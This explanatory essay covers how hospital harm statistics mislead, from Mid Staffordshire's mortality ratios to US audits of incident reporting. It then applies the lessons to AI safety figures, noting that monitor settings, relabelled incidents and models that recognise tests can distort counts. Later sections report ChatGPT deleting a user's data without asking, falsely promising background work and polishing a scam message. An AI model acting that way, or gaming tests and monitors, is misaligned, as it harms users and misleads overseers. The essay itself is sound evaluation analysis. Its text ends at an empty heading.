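A hospital's death rate, its deaths divided by its admissions, will be higher if it treats frail old people than if it mostly does knee operations. The hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR) is meant to adjust for such differences. Brian Jarman, a doctor at Imperial College London, developed it, and the company Dr Foster Intelligence published it for English hospitals in a yearly guide. In April 2007 the guide ranked Mid Staffordshire, a National Health Service (NHS) trust whose main hospital was in Stafford, fourth worst in the country. The people running and supervising the trust spent much of the next year disputing the statistics.

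### What happened in Stafford

The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), chaired by the barrister Robert Francis, describes appalling care between 2005 and 2008. Staff left patients in soiled sheets, put water out of their reach and didn't help those who couldn't feed themselves. Untrained staff decided which emergency patients most urgently needed treatment. Managers were preoccupied with saving money, meeting national targets and gaining foundation trust status.

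Many organisations were supposed to notice problems at the trust. It looked largely compliant with the national regulator's standards, and local scrutiny committees found no general failure. In the patient survey, its scores for respect and dignity were among the top fifth in England, although its staff were among the least satisfied in the country. The regional health authority supported the trust's successful application for foundation status.

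The national regulator, the Healthcare Commission, began an investigation in April 2008 and published a damning report a year later. Francis credits the discovery partly to the mortality figures but mainly to a group of patients and relatives led by Julie Bailey, whose mother had died in the hospital.

### Observed and expected deaths

The ratio compares the deaths a hospital recorded with the number a statistical model predicts for its patients:

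HSMR = 100 × observed deaths ÷ expected deaths

To get the expected number of deaths, statisticians use national records to estimate each patient's risk of dying, based on diagnosis, age, other illnesses, how poor the patient's area is, whether the admission was an emergency, and several other factors. They then add up the risks, so three patients with risks of 2%, 10% and 38% contribute a total of 0.5 expected deaths. The calculation covers 56 groups of diagnoses that account for about 80% of hospital deaths.

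A ratio of 100 means that a hospital's patients died as often as similar patients did nationally. Dr Foster called a hospital an outlier in its guide only if an average hospital would get such an extreme ratio by chance at most about one time in 500.

Jarman gave the two inquiries slightly different figures for Mid Staffordshire, because the underlying data and calculations had been updated in between.

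| Year | Deaths | Expected deaths | Ratio | Ratio in the earlier calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 879 | 749 | 117 | 124 |
| 2006/07 | 853 | 693 | 123 | 127 |
| 2007/08 | 946 | 836 | 113 | 116 |
| 2008/09 | 818 | 888 | 92 | |

Over the first three years, deaths exceeded the expected number by 492 in the earlier calculation and by 400 in the later one, though the number of recorded deaths was nearly the same in both. Neither figure is a count of people killed by bad care, and Jarman said that only an expert review of the case notes could provide one.

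The published ratio had also surprised the trust. Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?* gives it as 127 for 2005/06, but Dr Foster's monitoring tool had shown 114 for the same year. The company had since added new factors to the model and recalculated the national average. Recalculating the average can by itself raise a hospital's ratio. If the national death rate among similar patients falls by 10% and one hospital's rate stays the same, its ratio goes from 100 to 111.

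### How managers explained the number away

The trust's managers blamed coding, the work of turning patients' notes into standard codes for diagnoses and treatments. In June 2007 they told the board that there were "no obvious major underlying problems", because only 1.3% to 1.5% of patients had died, at or below the bottom of a national range of 1.5% to 3%. But these were crude death rates, which are not adjusted for how ill the patients were. Jarman later calculated that among emergency and other unplanned admissions, even the crude rate had been 9% above the national average in one year and 30% above it in the next.

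Staff reviewed the notes of some patients who had died, but they were checking the diagnosis codes, not the care the patients had received. The mortality ratio was especially high for fainting (301) and abdominal pain (220), so they read 9 of the 14 fainting cases and 6 of the 11 abdominal pain cases. They changed the diagnosis code in 12 of the 15.

Six of the ten worst-ranked trusts in England were in the regional authority's area, so it commissioned a study from Richard Lilford and Mohammed Mohammed at the University of Birmingham, mostly about possible faults in the ratio. The study was also meant to examine care for four conditions, but the researchers couldn't recruit enough nurses to collect the data and finished only two. Mid Staffordshire's ratios for those two were 109 and 113, so the study missed the conditions in which the trust looked worst. Meanwhile, the authority's representative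 told the regulator of foundation trusts that the authority had no concerns about quality at Mid Staffordshire.

The managers had some excuse, because the trust's coding was poor and Dr Foster had given little warning of the change and apologised for it. The company also sold its monitoring tool to the hospitals it ranked, which made it harder for them to trust. But its research director told the public inquiry that coding alone was extremely unlikely to explain the result. Francis compared the authority to the owner of a nuclear power station who hears of a possible radiation leak and investigates the informant before checking the plant.

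The Healthcare Commission had been receiving alerts about high death rates for particular conditions at the trust. In January 2008 its analysts thought that coding might explain several of them, but they still asked the trust for more information. The trust's response helped persuade the Commission to investigate.

### Lowering the ratio with a code

Changing how patients are coded can change the ratio substantially. Suppose a hospital has 500 deaths and 400 expected deaths, a ratio of 125. Its coders then recode 200 very sick patients as receiving palliative care, meaning care to relieve suffering rather than to cure. The model's estimate of each patient's risk of dying rises from 20% to 70%. This adds 100 expected deaths, and the ratio falls to 100.

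| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 500 | 500 |
| Expected deaths among the 200 patients | 40 | 140 |
| Expected deaths among everyone else | 360 | 360 |
| **Ratio** | **125** | **100** |

The hospital's ratio has gone from one of the worst in the country to average, though every patient has received exactly the same care. The new ratio is fairer if the 200 patients really were receiving palliative care, but otherwise it hides a problem.

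Jarman suspected something like this in the West Midlands. National guidance had widened the use of the palliative code in 2007, and during 2008 three trusts in the region, including Mid Staffordshire, began using it far more than other trusts. Walsall, one of the three, said it had found too few patients with the code and told its coders to correct this, but that they had misread the instruction and used the code too often. Francis found no evidence of a dishonest plan at any of the three, but thought the figures were open to manipulation and needed independent audits.

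The fall in Mid Staffordshire's own ratio from 113 to 92 is hard to attribute to the palliative code. In the table above, expected deaths were 5.1% of admissions in both of the last two years, while actual deaths fell from 5.8% to 4.7%. Care may have improved once investigators arrived. Some of the drop could also come from changes in the records, since the trust's coding manager said the trust had previously counted people who were dead on arrival as admissions. The palliative code may still have mattered if the hospital was admitting healthier patients, because expected deaths should then have fallen and the code would have hidden that fall.

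Whatever the cause, the new ratio did not reflect conditions on the wards. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* notes that Dr Foster's 2009 guide listed Mid Staffordshire among the most improved hospitals in England at about the time the regulator called it "appalling".

### A small signal in a lot of noise

Lilford thought the ratio could not have worked even with perfect coding. In *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, Lilford and Pronovost (2010) argue that preventable deaths are too few to affect the total much. Both cared about safety, and Pronovost had led the Michigan catheter project. They take the Harvard study's results to mean that about one hospital death in 20 is preventable. Here is what that implies for hospitals with 1,000 expected deaths.

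| Preventable deaths | Other deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 95 |
| 50 (average) | 950 | 100 |
| 100 (twice the average) | 950 | 105 |
| 300 (six times the average) | 950 | 125 |

Chance alone would put an average hospital of this size between about 94 and 106 in most years, so a hospital with twice the average number of preventable deaths could still fall within that range. Bad care alone could explain a ratio of 125, roughly Mid Staffordshire's in 2007, only if the hospital had six times the average number of preventable deaths. Ratios in the West Midlands ranged from 89 to 146. Lilford and Pronovost find it implausible that care varies that much, and think most of the spread comes from differences between patients that the model fails to capture.

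Adjusting for those differences can even make the comparison between hospitals less fair. Suppose diabetes adds 6 percentage points to a patient's risk in Glasgow and 2 points in a richer suburb, and the model uses the average of 4. It will then predict too few deaths among Glasgow's diabetics and too many among the suburb's, and Glasgow's hospital will look worse than it is. Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues (2009) tested the ratio for this fault by checking whether risk factors had the same relation to death in different hospitals. The Birmingham report had concluded that the relation differed between hospitals.

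In the most direct test, Hogan and colleagues compared each trust's mortality ratio with the share of its deaths judged avoidable, across the 34 English trusts in their review. A trust with a ratio of 115 had an avoidable share only 0.3 percentage points higher than one with 105, and the difference could easily have been chance (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.7). A newer official ratio, which the NHS introduced after the scandal, was no better an indicator of avoidable deaths.

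If all the extra deaths at the trust with a ratio of 115 had been avoidable, its avoidable share would have been more than 8 points higher. The avoidable shares are only rough estimates, but they show nothing close to a difference that large. Some reviewers may also have known the trusts' reputations, which would have made the link look stronger than it was.

The doctors' judgements are also imperfect, because they depend on what the chart records. If a patient became dehydrated because nobody moved the water jug within reach, the chart may mention only kidney failure. Reviews are also a poor way to rank hospitals. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, criticise a government plan to rank English hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year. With about 140 trusts, that is 14 deaths per trust and perhaps one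 avoidable death for every two trusts, which is too few to rank them reliably.

Defenders of the ratio reply that they meant it as a reason to investigate a hospital, not as a verdict on it. Jarman called it a signpost, and found that patients were more dissatisfied at the hospitals with the highest ratios. The ratio was high at Stafford, which had passed inspections and surveys. The Birmingham study also examined deaths among low-risk patients at George Eliot, the trust with the region's highest ratio. Reviewers thought that poor care might have contributed to 30% of these deaths and had caused another 3%.

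Both examples are limited because nobody looked as closely at hospitals with ordinary ratios. Lilford and Pronovost suspect that an inquiry would have found other hospitals just as bad, and argue that an investigation is itself a punishment. They would rather check directly whether staff give the right treatment. A high ratio doesn't even show which ward has the problem, but finding that patients aren't getting blood thinners before hip replacements shows staff what to fix.

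A high ratio is still a good enough reason to visit the wards, because an unnecessary visit does little harm compared with missing another Stafford. But it is a poor reason to punish anyone, and a low ratio shouldn't reassure anyone that a hospital is safe.

### Finding complications in the bills

American hospitals face financial penalties based partly on similar data. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality developed the patient safety indicators, which use the codes that hospitals put on their bills. A program looks for codes that suggest a complication, such as a blood clot after surgery, and divides the number of cases by the number of patients at risk. This is far cheaper than having doctors read charts, and it covers every patient.

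But a billing code may be wrong, or may describe a problem the patient already had. In 2016 Bradford Winters and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reviewed studies that had checked such codes against medical records. Only five of the 21 measures had enough data to combine. Of those, only the measure for accidental cuts and punctures during procedures met the reviewers' standard, which required the records to confirm at least 80% of flagged cases. The studies of that measure still disagreed considerably.

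Since October 2014 Medicare has nevertheless cut payments by 1% to the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores for complications and infections, and a combination of these indicators forms part of the score. The worst quarter would still lose money even if every hospital halved its complications. A hospital can also improve its position by recording fewer of its complications.

A hospital can also record fewer complications by looking for them less often. Deep vein clots often cause no obvious symptoms, so doctors find many of them only if they order a scan. Karl Bilimoria and colleagues at Northwestern University (2013) studied surgical patients on Medicare at nearly 2,800 hospitals and sorted the hospitals by how often they scanned for clots.

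| | Quarter of hospitals that scanned least | Quarter that scanned most |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 |
| Clots per 1,000 patients, adjusted for risk | 5.0 | 13.5 |

The hospitals that scanned most appeared to have nearly three times as many clots. This is surveillance bias, in which those who look harder for harm appear to cause more of it. Some hospitals may have scanned more because their patients had more clots. But hospitals with better facilities and accreditation also had higher clot rates, even though they gave preventive treatment slightly more often. That is hard to explain if the clot rate mainly measures bad care. A patient who chose a hospital for its low clot rate might well pick one that was failing to detect clots.

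### Compliance data used as a safety ranking

AI developers and regulators are now producing figures with the same weaknesses. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often compare systems using data that was collected for monitoring or legal compliance and never designed for comparison. Its main example is driverless cars. California required companies testing these cars to report each disengagement, meaning each time the automated system stopped driving and a human took over. A company could have fewer disengagements because its software was better, or because it tested on easier streets. National crash reports have other problems, including duplicates, unverified details and no mileage figures from which to calculate crash rates.

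Lin and colleagues want anyone making a comparison to state the claim first, then the evidence needed to support it. The event being counted has to reflect the kind of safety in question. The systems need comparable exposure and working conditions, and someone has to explain how events get into the data and who controls access to them. They call this an evaluation contract. The proposal hasn't been tested, and it leaves open what to do when a developer, who usually has the best records and the most to gain from a flattering result, won't share the data.

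Three common AI safety figures can all change while the risk to users stays the same.

| Figure | What could raise it | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts from an automated monitor | A stricter monitor, or one that covers more agents | A higher threshold for alerts |
| Incidents a developer discloses | A wider search of its records, or a new legal duty to report | Deleting transcripts sooner, or relabelling incidents as authorised |
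| Failures in tests before release | Harder tests, or more attempts at each task | Training on similar tests, or a model that recognises it is being tested |

Alert counts are the easiest to misread, because two monitors can give very different results for the same actions, as Anthropic's did with the Claude Mythos 5 run. A developer that switched from the stricter monitor to the more lenient one could report a large fall in alerts without changing the agent. To compare two months fairly, the developer would have to run the same version of the monitor on both.

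Relabelling an incident is much like adding a palliative code. Suppose a developer finds 40 cases in which agents deleted customers' files, then decides that the customers had authorised 15 of the deletions, which reduces the count to 25. The change may be correct, since people do sometimes ask agents to delete things and regret it. Outsiders could tell only by reading some of the 15 transcripts, just as somebody would have to read patients' notes to check whether those patients were receiving palliative care.

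Test scores depend on the rules of the test. A model that misbehaves in 2% of attempts will fail 2% of tasks if it gets one attempt at each, but about 18% if it gets ten and a single misbehaviour counts as failure. A score can also improve because the model has learned what tests look like, and its behaviour with customers may be no better. Comparing a new model with an old one therefore requires running both on the same tests under the same rules, preferably including tests that neither has seen.

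The developer that looks hardest for incidents can appear the most dangerous, like the hospital that scans most. Suppose two developers each have 100 serious incidents in a year. One searches all its transcripts and finds 80, while the other waits for complaints and hears of 5. The first appears 16 times as dangerous as the second. If it then halves its real incidents and still finds 80% of them, it will report 40, eight times as many as its rival. A regulator that fined companies by the number of incidents they disclosed would give them a financial reason to stop looking.

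Publishing how much each developer searched would help, but even a search of every transcript can be careless. One outside team could compare developers more fairly by taking a random sample of comparable work from each and searching the samples in the same way, although random samples are of little use for rare accidents.

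## Massachusetts hospitals in 2018: did care become safer?

By 2018 American hospitals had spent nearly two decades on the reforms that followed *To Err Is Human*. To find out how much these had achieved, David Bates, a doctor at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and his colleagues reviewed a random sample of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals that year. *The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023) reports at least one adverse event in 23.6% of those admissions. The Harvard team found adverse events in 3.7% of New York admissions in 1984. The 2018 rate is more than six times as high, but the two teams counted different things and searched for them in different ways, so the difference doesn't by itself show that hospitals became more dangerous.

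### Reading a chart for clues

The Massachusetts nurses looked for triggers, which are clues in a record that care may have harmed the patient. PSNet's *Triggers and Trigger Tools* gives the example of naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids. A patient on a ward who needs naloxone may have had too much morphine, so a naloxone order is a good reason to read that part of the record closely.

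The best-known list of such clues is the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's Global Trigger Tool. *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events* (Griffin and Resar, 2009) describes the procedure.

1. Every two weeks the hospital picks 10 records at random from adults who stayed at least 24 hours.
2. Two reviewers, preferably experienced nurses, separately search each record for triggers. They start with the discharge codes and summary, then move on to drugs and laboratory results. They stop after 20 minutes, however thick the record is.
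3. When they find a trigger, they read the notes around it for signs of harm. A test showing that a patient's blood clots far too slowly isn't harm in itself, so they check whether the patient bled.
4. They grade any harm from E (temporary harm that needed treatment) to I (death). Grades A to D are for errors that hurt nobody, which the tool ignores.
5. The two reviewers agree on a joint list. A doctor who has not read the records questions them about it and makes the final decision.
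6. The hospital divides the number of events by patient-days and plots the rate over time.

The time limit is there because early reviewers tended to choose the thin records of short stays, which would have made the sample unrepresentative.

Most triggers don't lead reviewers to an adverse event. *Assessing the development and implementation of the Global Trigger Tool method* found 483 cases in Sicilian hospitals in which a blood transfusion was the only trigger, with just two adverse events among them. Reviewers also count harm they find without a trigger, which made up 60 of the 348 events in *Detection of adverse events in older adults undergoing surgery*.

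The Global Trigger Tool probably finds so many more events than the Harvard method mainly because its threshold for harm is lower, though it also has more triggers (53 compared with 18, according to *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*). The Harvard team counted an injury only if it led to a longer stay or a disability at discharge, whereas the Global Trigger Tool counts any unintended physical injury from care that needs extra monitoring or treatment. Suppose a diabetic patient's blood sugar drops too low after an insulin injection, and the patient feels shaky until a nurse brings orange juice. The low sugar reading is a trigger and the shakiness counts as harm. The Harvard reviewers would not have counted the episode, because the patient went home well and on time.

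Griffin and Resar made two other choices with trends in mind. Reviewers do not judge whether harm was preventable, since that standard shifts as medicine advances. They also leave out omissions as far as possible, so they count a stroke caused by a blood thinner but not a stroke in a patient whose high blood pressure nobody treated. These choices make the count steadier, but a hospital that became much better at diagnosis might see no change in its rate.

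### Six times as many, the same, or half

Bates's team used the Global Trigger Tool's definition of harm but drew up its own triggers from earlier research and asked 80 local experts to review them. The nurses passed possible events to doctors, who confirmed 978. Drugs caused 39.0% of these events, and operations or other procedures caused 30.4%.

One can get almost any trend by choosing which results to set beside those from New York.

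| | New York, 1984 | Massachusetts, 2018 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions with any adverse event | 3.7% | 23.6% | More than six times higher |
| Admissions with a negligent injury (1984) or a serious preventable one (2018) | 1.0% | 1.0% | None |
| Deaths from adverse events per 1,000 admissions | 5.0 | 2.5 | Half |

None of these comparisons is fair. The second row compares harm judged negligent with harm judged preventable, which is a milder judgement. The third seems the most promising, because the definition of death doesn't vary between studies, but it rests on only seven deaths in Massachusetts. Chance could produce seven if the true rate were anywhere from about 1 to 5 per 1,000. Doctors in both studies also had to decide whether care or disease had killed the patient.

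Leaving out the milder injuries closes much of the gap in the first row. Only 316 of the Massachusetts events, about 11 per 100 admissions, were serious, meaning that they needed substantial treatment or slowed the patient's recovery. That rate is still three times New York's, though even this threshold is probably lower than the one used in New York.

The researchers acknowledged other differences, according to Fierce Healthcare. They counted several types of event that earlier studies had not, and hospitals had become better at detecting infections. But the researchers excluded harm already present when the patient arrived, which the Harvard team had included. Without injuries from earlier care, the New York rate would have been nearer 2%, and the gap would be wider.

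The patients also differed. The Massachusetts sample contained only adults, while New York's included newborns, who were seldom injured. Since 1984 hospitals have moved a lot of surgery and other treatment to outpatient clinics, so the people they still admit tend to be sicker. The mix of patients can affect the rate of adverse events more than anything else. In the study of older surgical patients, 75.3% had an adverse event, and even within Massachusetts the larger hospitals had rates of about 40% or more.

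A fair comparison over time therefore needs the same definition of harm, an equally thorough search and a similar mix of patients. Rereading the 1984 charts with the 2018 definition would meet the first condition but not fully meet the second, because nobody can recover what clinicians in 1984 never wrote down. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Q&A* with Bates and two of his co-authors says that the study's results are not directly comparable with the Harvard team's.

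### North Carolina, 2002 to 2007

Christopher Landrigan and colleagues came much closer to a fair comparison in *Temporal Trends in Rates of Patient Harm Resulting from Medical Care* (2010). They chose North Carolina because its hospitals had been unusually active in safety work. Nurses used the Global Trigger Tool to review about 10 admissions per quarter at each of 10 hospitals, over six years, and doctors then judged the suspected harms. The nurses read the records in random order. If they had started with 2002 and gradually become better at spotting harm or readier to count it, the later years would have looked more dangerous even if care had not changed.

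Reviewers from the hospitals' own staff found 588 harms in 2,341 admissions, or 25 per 100. AHRQ reports that 18% of patients were harmed. Adjusted for differences between patients, the rate fell by 1% a year, which could easily have been chance (95% confidence interval from a 6% fall to a 4% rise).

The confidence interval for the change in overall harm runs from a fall of about 27% to a rise of about 22% over the five years between the first year and the last. A second set of reviewers, from outside the hospitals, found that preventable harm fell by 8% a year, or about a third over the period, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. The study therefore makes a large improvement in overall harm unlikely, though it could have missed a modest one.

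If we add Massachusetts to the series, total harm rises from 25 to 35 events per 100 admissions, while preventable harm falls by half, from about 16 to 8. Reviewers in both states used much the same definition of harm, but the North Carolina reviewers thought 63% of harms were preventable and the Massachusetts reviewers only 23%. Hospitals may have eliminated a lot of preventable harm in those years, but it seems at least as likely that the two groups of doctors had different ideas of what was preventable, because reviewers agree poorly on that question even within one study.

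### The national figures, 2010 to 2019

The best evidence of improvement comes from the Medicare Patient Safety Monitoring System, which the US government ran for almost 20 years. Its staff checked patients' records for 21 adverse events, including falls, pressure ulcers and several infections. UConn Today's *JAMA Study* describes an analysis of 244,542 patients at 3,156 hospitals.

| Patients admitted for | Events per 1,000 discharges, 2010 | 2019 | Change |
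|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 218 | 139 | −36% |
| Heart failure | 168 | 116 | −31% |
| Pneumonia | 195 | 119 | −39% |
| Major surgery | 204 | 130 | −36% |
| Anything else (from 2012) | 70 | 70 | None |

These are large falls, and a fixed list of events is a good basis for measuring a trend. Separating patients by condition also partly accounts for changes in the mix of patients. After the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and the type of hospital as well, even the last group improved by about 3% a year, or nearly a fifth over seven years.

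The improvement in that last group appears only after adjustment, which implies that its patients were becoming sicker. They may have been, but hospitals may also have been recording more of their patients' illnesses. In that case, the adjustment would create an improvement that never happened, much as extra palliative care codes can lower a mortality ratio. The other four groups don't have this problem, because their raw rates also fell.

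A fixed list also misses any harm that isn't on it. An editorial published with the study, summarised by Healthcare Dive, criticised the system for tracking harm from only three groups of drugs: digoxin (a heart drug), drugs that lower blood sugar, and blood thinners. This is a serious gap, because drugs were the largest source of harm in Massachusetts. The editorial also objected that no group's rate had fallen by half. That is a fair criticism of hospitals, but it isn't evidence against the finding that their rates fell.

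Death certificates show the opposite trend. *A recent two-fold increase in medical adverse event deaths among US inpatients* (Oura and Sajantila, 2022) found that deaths attributed to adverse events rose by nearly 16% a year from 2014 to 2019, enough to double in five years. But certificates listed an adverse event as the underlying cause in only 0.24% of deaths over the longer period from 1999. With so few, a small change in how willing doctors are to name medical care as the cause could double the number. I don't think this evidence is strong enough to overrule reviewers who read whole charts.

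The national series can't simply be extended past 2019. According to AHRQ's *Quality and Safety Review System (QSRS)*, the old system collected its last data for that year, and a new one covering more than 40 types of event replaced it in 2020. The pandemic began the same year and also affected the rates. AONL's *COVID-19 surges linked to greater risks for all hospitalized patients* describes a study of 40,737 Medicare patients under the new system, which found 59 adverse events per 1,000 admissions in weeks with fewer COVID-19 patients and 97 in weeks with more. Patients without COVID-19 were also at greater risk in those weeks. A difference between 2019 and 2021 could therefore come from the new method, the pandemic or a lasting change in care.

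### What probably improved

Harm remained common. Federal audits also found that 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in 2008 and about a quarter in 2018 (Advisory Board, 2022). But a high rate in 2018 does not rule out some improvement.

Better detection probably hides some of the improvement in safety since 1984. It is a weaker explanation for the North Carolina results, because the same reviewers used the same tool on records from every year, unless the records became much more complete between 2002 and 2007.

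The evidence best fits the view that harm fell where hospitals targeted a specific cause. Many of the events on the national list, such as infections and patient falls, were targets of safety campaigns, and central line infections had also declined in Michigan and England. A hospital that prevents such infections may still have as many reactions to antibiotics as before, so its total harm changes much less. Mark Metersky, a researcher on the national study, told UConn Today that the country's safety efforts seemed to be working. They may be, but the study had no comparison group, so some of the decline could have been under way anyway, as it was with catheter infections in England.

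### When a language model reads the chart

Bates would like hospitals to monitor for harm automatically, which would make it affordable to check every patient. Language models may make this practical. VUMC News' *AI finds drug safety signals in clinical notes* (2026) describes a study at several centres that tested whether the models could find harmful immune reactions to immune checkpoint inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs. These reactions can affect organs from the colon to the heart. Clinicians often mention them only in free text, so finding them has required either human readers or software tailored to one drug and one hospital's way of writing.

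In AHRQ's national system, people answer factual questions about each patient's chart, and a fixed program determines from their answers whether an adverse event occurred, according to AHRQ's *QSRS 2020–2024 Sampling Design and Weighting Methodology*. This leaves less room for opinion than asking a doctor to judge whether one occurred. AHRQ has also built a prototype that uses language models to read the charts, and says the prototype greatly reduced time and cost compared with human readers.

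Replacing the human readers with a model would interrupt the series again. If the model detected injuries that people miss, such as a bruise recorded on page 900 of a chart, hospitals would look more dangerous even if care had not changed. AHRQ could measure the effect by having both people and the model review the same charts for a year, and it would need to repeat the comparison whenever it changed the model.

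### An upset user as a trigger

OpenAI uses its own trigger, a worsening in the user's mood, to find ChatGPT's failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI models search past conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for this trigger. The models consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change in mood, and group the failures they find into common themes.

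In one conversation, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant or suggest a backup. It wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the user later complained that the data was gone. A reviewer who saw only the code might have found nothing wrong with it. In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times, although it couldn't do background work, and the user waited for hours.

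Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. They are therefore a good place to look for kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for, but a poor basis for a count. If the mood worsened in 5% of conversations, and those were twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they would make up less than 10% of all conversations with violations. The Harvard screeners, by comparison, flagged 89% of the records they should have.

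The method also depends on a user being present and getting upset. A user who likes a wrong answer shows no sign of trouble, and neither does one who has left an agent running overnight. The method can also miss harm to other people. In one case, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges looked at that conversation only because the user mentioned their own distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

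### Comparing one model with the next

When OpenAI tested three of its models as judges, GPT-5 was the best at finding real failures without raising false alarms, followed by the older o3 and then o1. Better judges help developers find failures, but they also make it harder to compare failure counts over time. Suppose an old model fails in 100 of 10,000 conversations and the judge catches half, so the developer records 50 failures. The next model fails in 70 of 10,000, but a better judge catches 80% of them, so the developer records 56. The recorded number has risen by 12% even though actual failures have fallen by 30%.

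The developer can avoid this by using the same judge, with the same instructions, on both models' conversations. If it has kept the old transcripts, it can use the newest judge on both sets. This is easier than rereading hospital charts, since a transcript from two years ago can be as detailed as one from today.

A frozen judge may still detect one model's mistakes more easily than another's, especially if the judge is a copy of one of the models. Sheahan reports that the judges found GPT-5 less warm than GPT-4o but less prone to untrue statements, and GPT-5.1 better than GPT-5 at following instructions. These findings matched users' comments and OpenAI's release notes. The agreement is reassuring, but it tests only whether the judges can detect differences that people already knew about.

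A developer also can't keep its users' expectations constant. People who have become used to good answers may lose patience with a mistake they would have tolerated a year earlier, and the trigger would then fire more often even if the agent's behaviour hadn't changed. To measure a trend, it would be better to have the judge read a random sample of conversations, whatever the user's mood.

The mix of tasks has to stay the same too. In this invented example, an agent's successor causes half as many accidents on every kind of task.

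| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 90,000 | 50,000 |
| Accidents per 1,000 short tasks | 1 | 0.5 |
| Long tasks | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Accidents per 1,000 long tasks | 10 | 5 |
| **Accidents per 1,000 tasks overall** | **1.9** | **2.75** |

The overall rate rises by 45% because customers trust the new agent with more long tasks, which are riskier. Applying the new agent's rates to the old mix of tasks gives 0.95 accidents per 1,000 tasks, half the old rate.

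Running both agents on the same tasks would also remove the effect, but only for tasks that both can do. Customers will give a new agent some jobs that its predecessor could not have attempted, and those jobs have no earlier accident rate for comparison.

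## The US Inspector General's audits and AI reporting laws

Most of the studies described so far had outsiders search records. Hospitals usually learn of accidents more cheaply, by asking staff to fill in a form when something goes wrong. The Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the programmes of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), has twice measured how many injuries the hospitals' own systems miss. Its reviewers first searched Medicare patients' records for injuries, using triggers much like those in Massachusetts, and then asked each hospital whether it had recorded the same injuries. The results matter for AI because several governments now require developers to report serious incidents, and those rules mostly rely on the developer to notice them.

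### Injuries the hospitals had not recorded

The first audit, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), examined 293 injuries among patients who left hospital in October 2008. All 189 hospitals involved had a reporting system, but staff had reported only 40 of the injuries. They were no better at reporting the most serious injuries, having reported two of the 18 that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported injuries included fatal bleeding in four patients who had received blood thinners.

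The second audit did the same for October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the main figures, which come from hospitals' answers in 2023.

| | October 2008 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries the auditors traced | 293 | 266 |
| Captured by the hospital | 14% | about 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | | 16% |
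| Captured injuries that the hospital investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 with enough information |
| Investigated injuries that led to changes | 5 | 11 |

The auditors could confirm only 94 of the 266 events, or about a third, as captured by hospitals, though the second report's title, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, might suggest that hospitals captured the other half. Some cases were unclear, perhaps partly because five years had passed before anyone asked about them.

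Some of the hospitals' apparent improvement from 14% comes from counting more systems, and doesn't show that staff had become more willing to report. The first audit looked for injuries in incident reporting systems. The second also counted injuries found by other kinds of surveillance, and reviews of medical records had flagged 54% of the injuries that hospitals captured.

### Why staff did not report

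The auditors asked hospital administrators why staff had not filed reports on the 2008 injuries. The administrators thought staff would not have seen most of these injuries as reportable.

| Reason | Share of all injuries |
|---|---|
| There was no visible error | 12% |
| The injury was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| It did little harm, or staff put it right | 11% |
| It was not on the hospital's list of events to report | 9% |
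| It happens often | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared after the patient went home | 5% |
| The patient had had similar problems before | 4% |
| No reason given | 2% |
| **Staff did not see it as reportable** | **62%** |
| **Staff usually report this kind of injury but did not this time** | **25%** |

Many staff seem to have thought the forms were only for errors, but administrators also wanted reports of injuries that no error had caused. Administrators at 34 of the hospitals told the auditors that they expected staff to report any harm, but none of the 34 hospitals kept a list of what staff had to report.

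Fear of punishment, a well-known reason for not reporting, is not in the table. That may be because the auditors asked administrators, who are unlikely to say that their staff are afraid of them. But staff not knowing what to report would explain many missing reports even in a hospital where nobody was afraid.

The reasons hospitals missed injuries had changed little by the second audit. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed injuries to be harm. Another 18% were of a kind the hospital did not normally record, although Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) gives this figure as 16%. It also reports that 20% were hard to tell apart from the patient's disease.

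Hospitals also have to report some injuries to the government. A companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), found that federal or state rules covered 15 of the 94 injuries that hospitals had captured, and that the hospitals had reported five of those 15. They reported four of the nine infections that Medicare's rules covered, even though a hospital that doesn't routinely report such infections can lose 1% of its Medicare payments. They reported one of the eight injuries that state rules covered, and the seven they didn't report included two deaths.

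Hospitals voluntarily reported seven more injuries, so 12 of the 266 are known to have been reported to anyone outside the hospital. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the auditors could not count confidential reports to the safety organisations that Congress authorised in 2005.

The memo attributes much of the underreporting to confusion. One hospital did not report an infection because its staff thought the patient had arrived with it, but the auditors' doctors found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Nobody was likely to correct such mistakes. The private bodies that inspect most American hospitals told auditors during the first audit that they examined how a hospital collects reports only if they had already found a problem.

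### What pilots report

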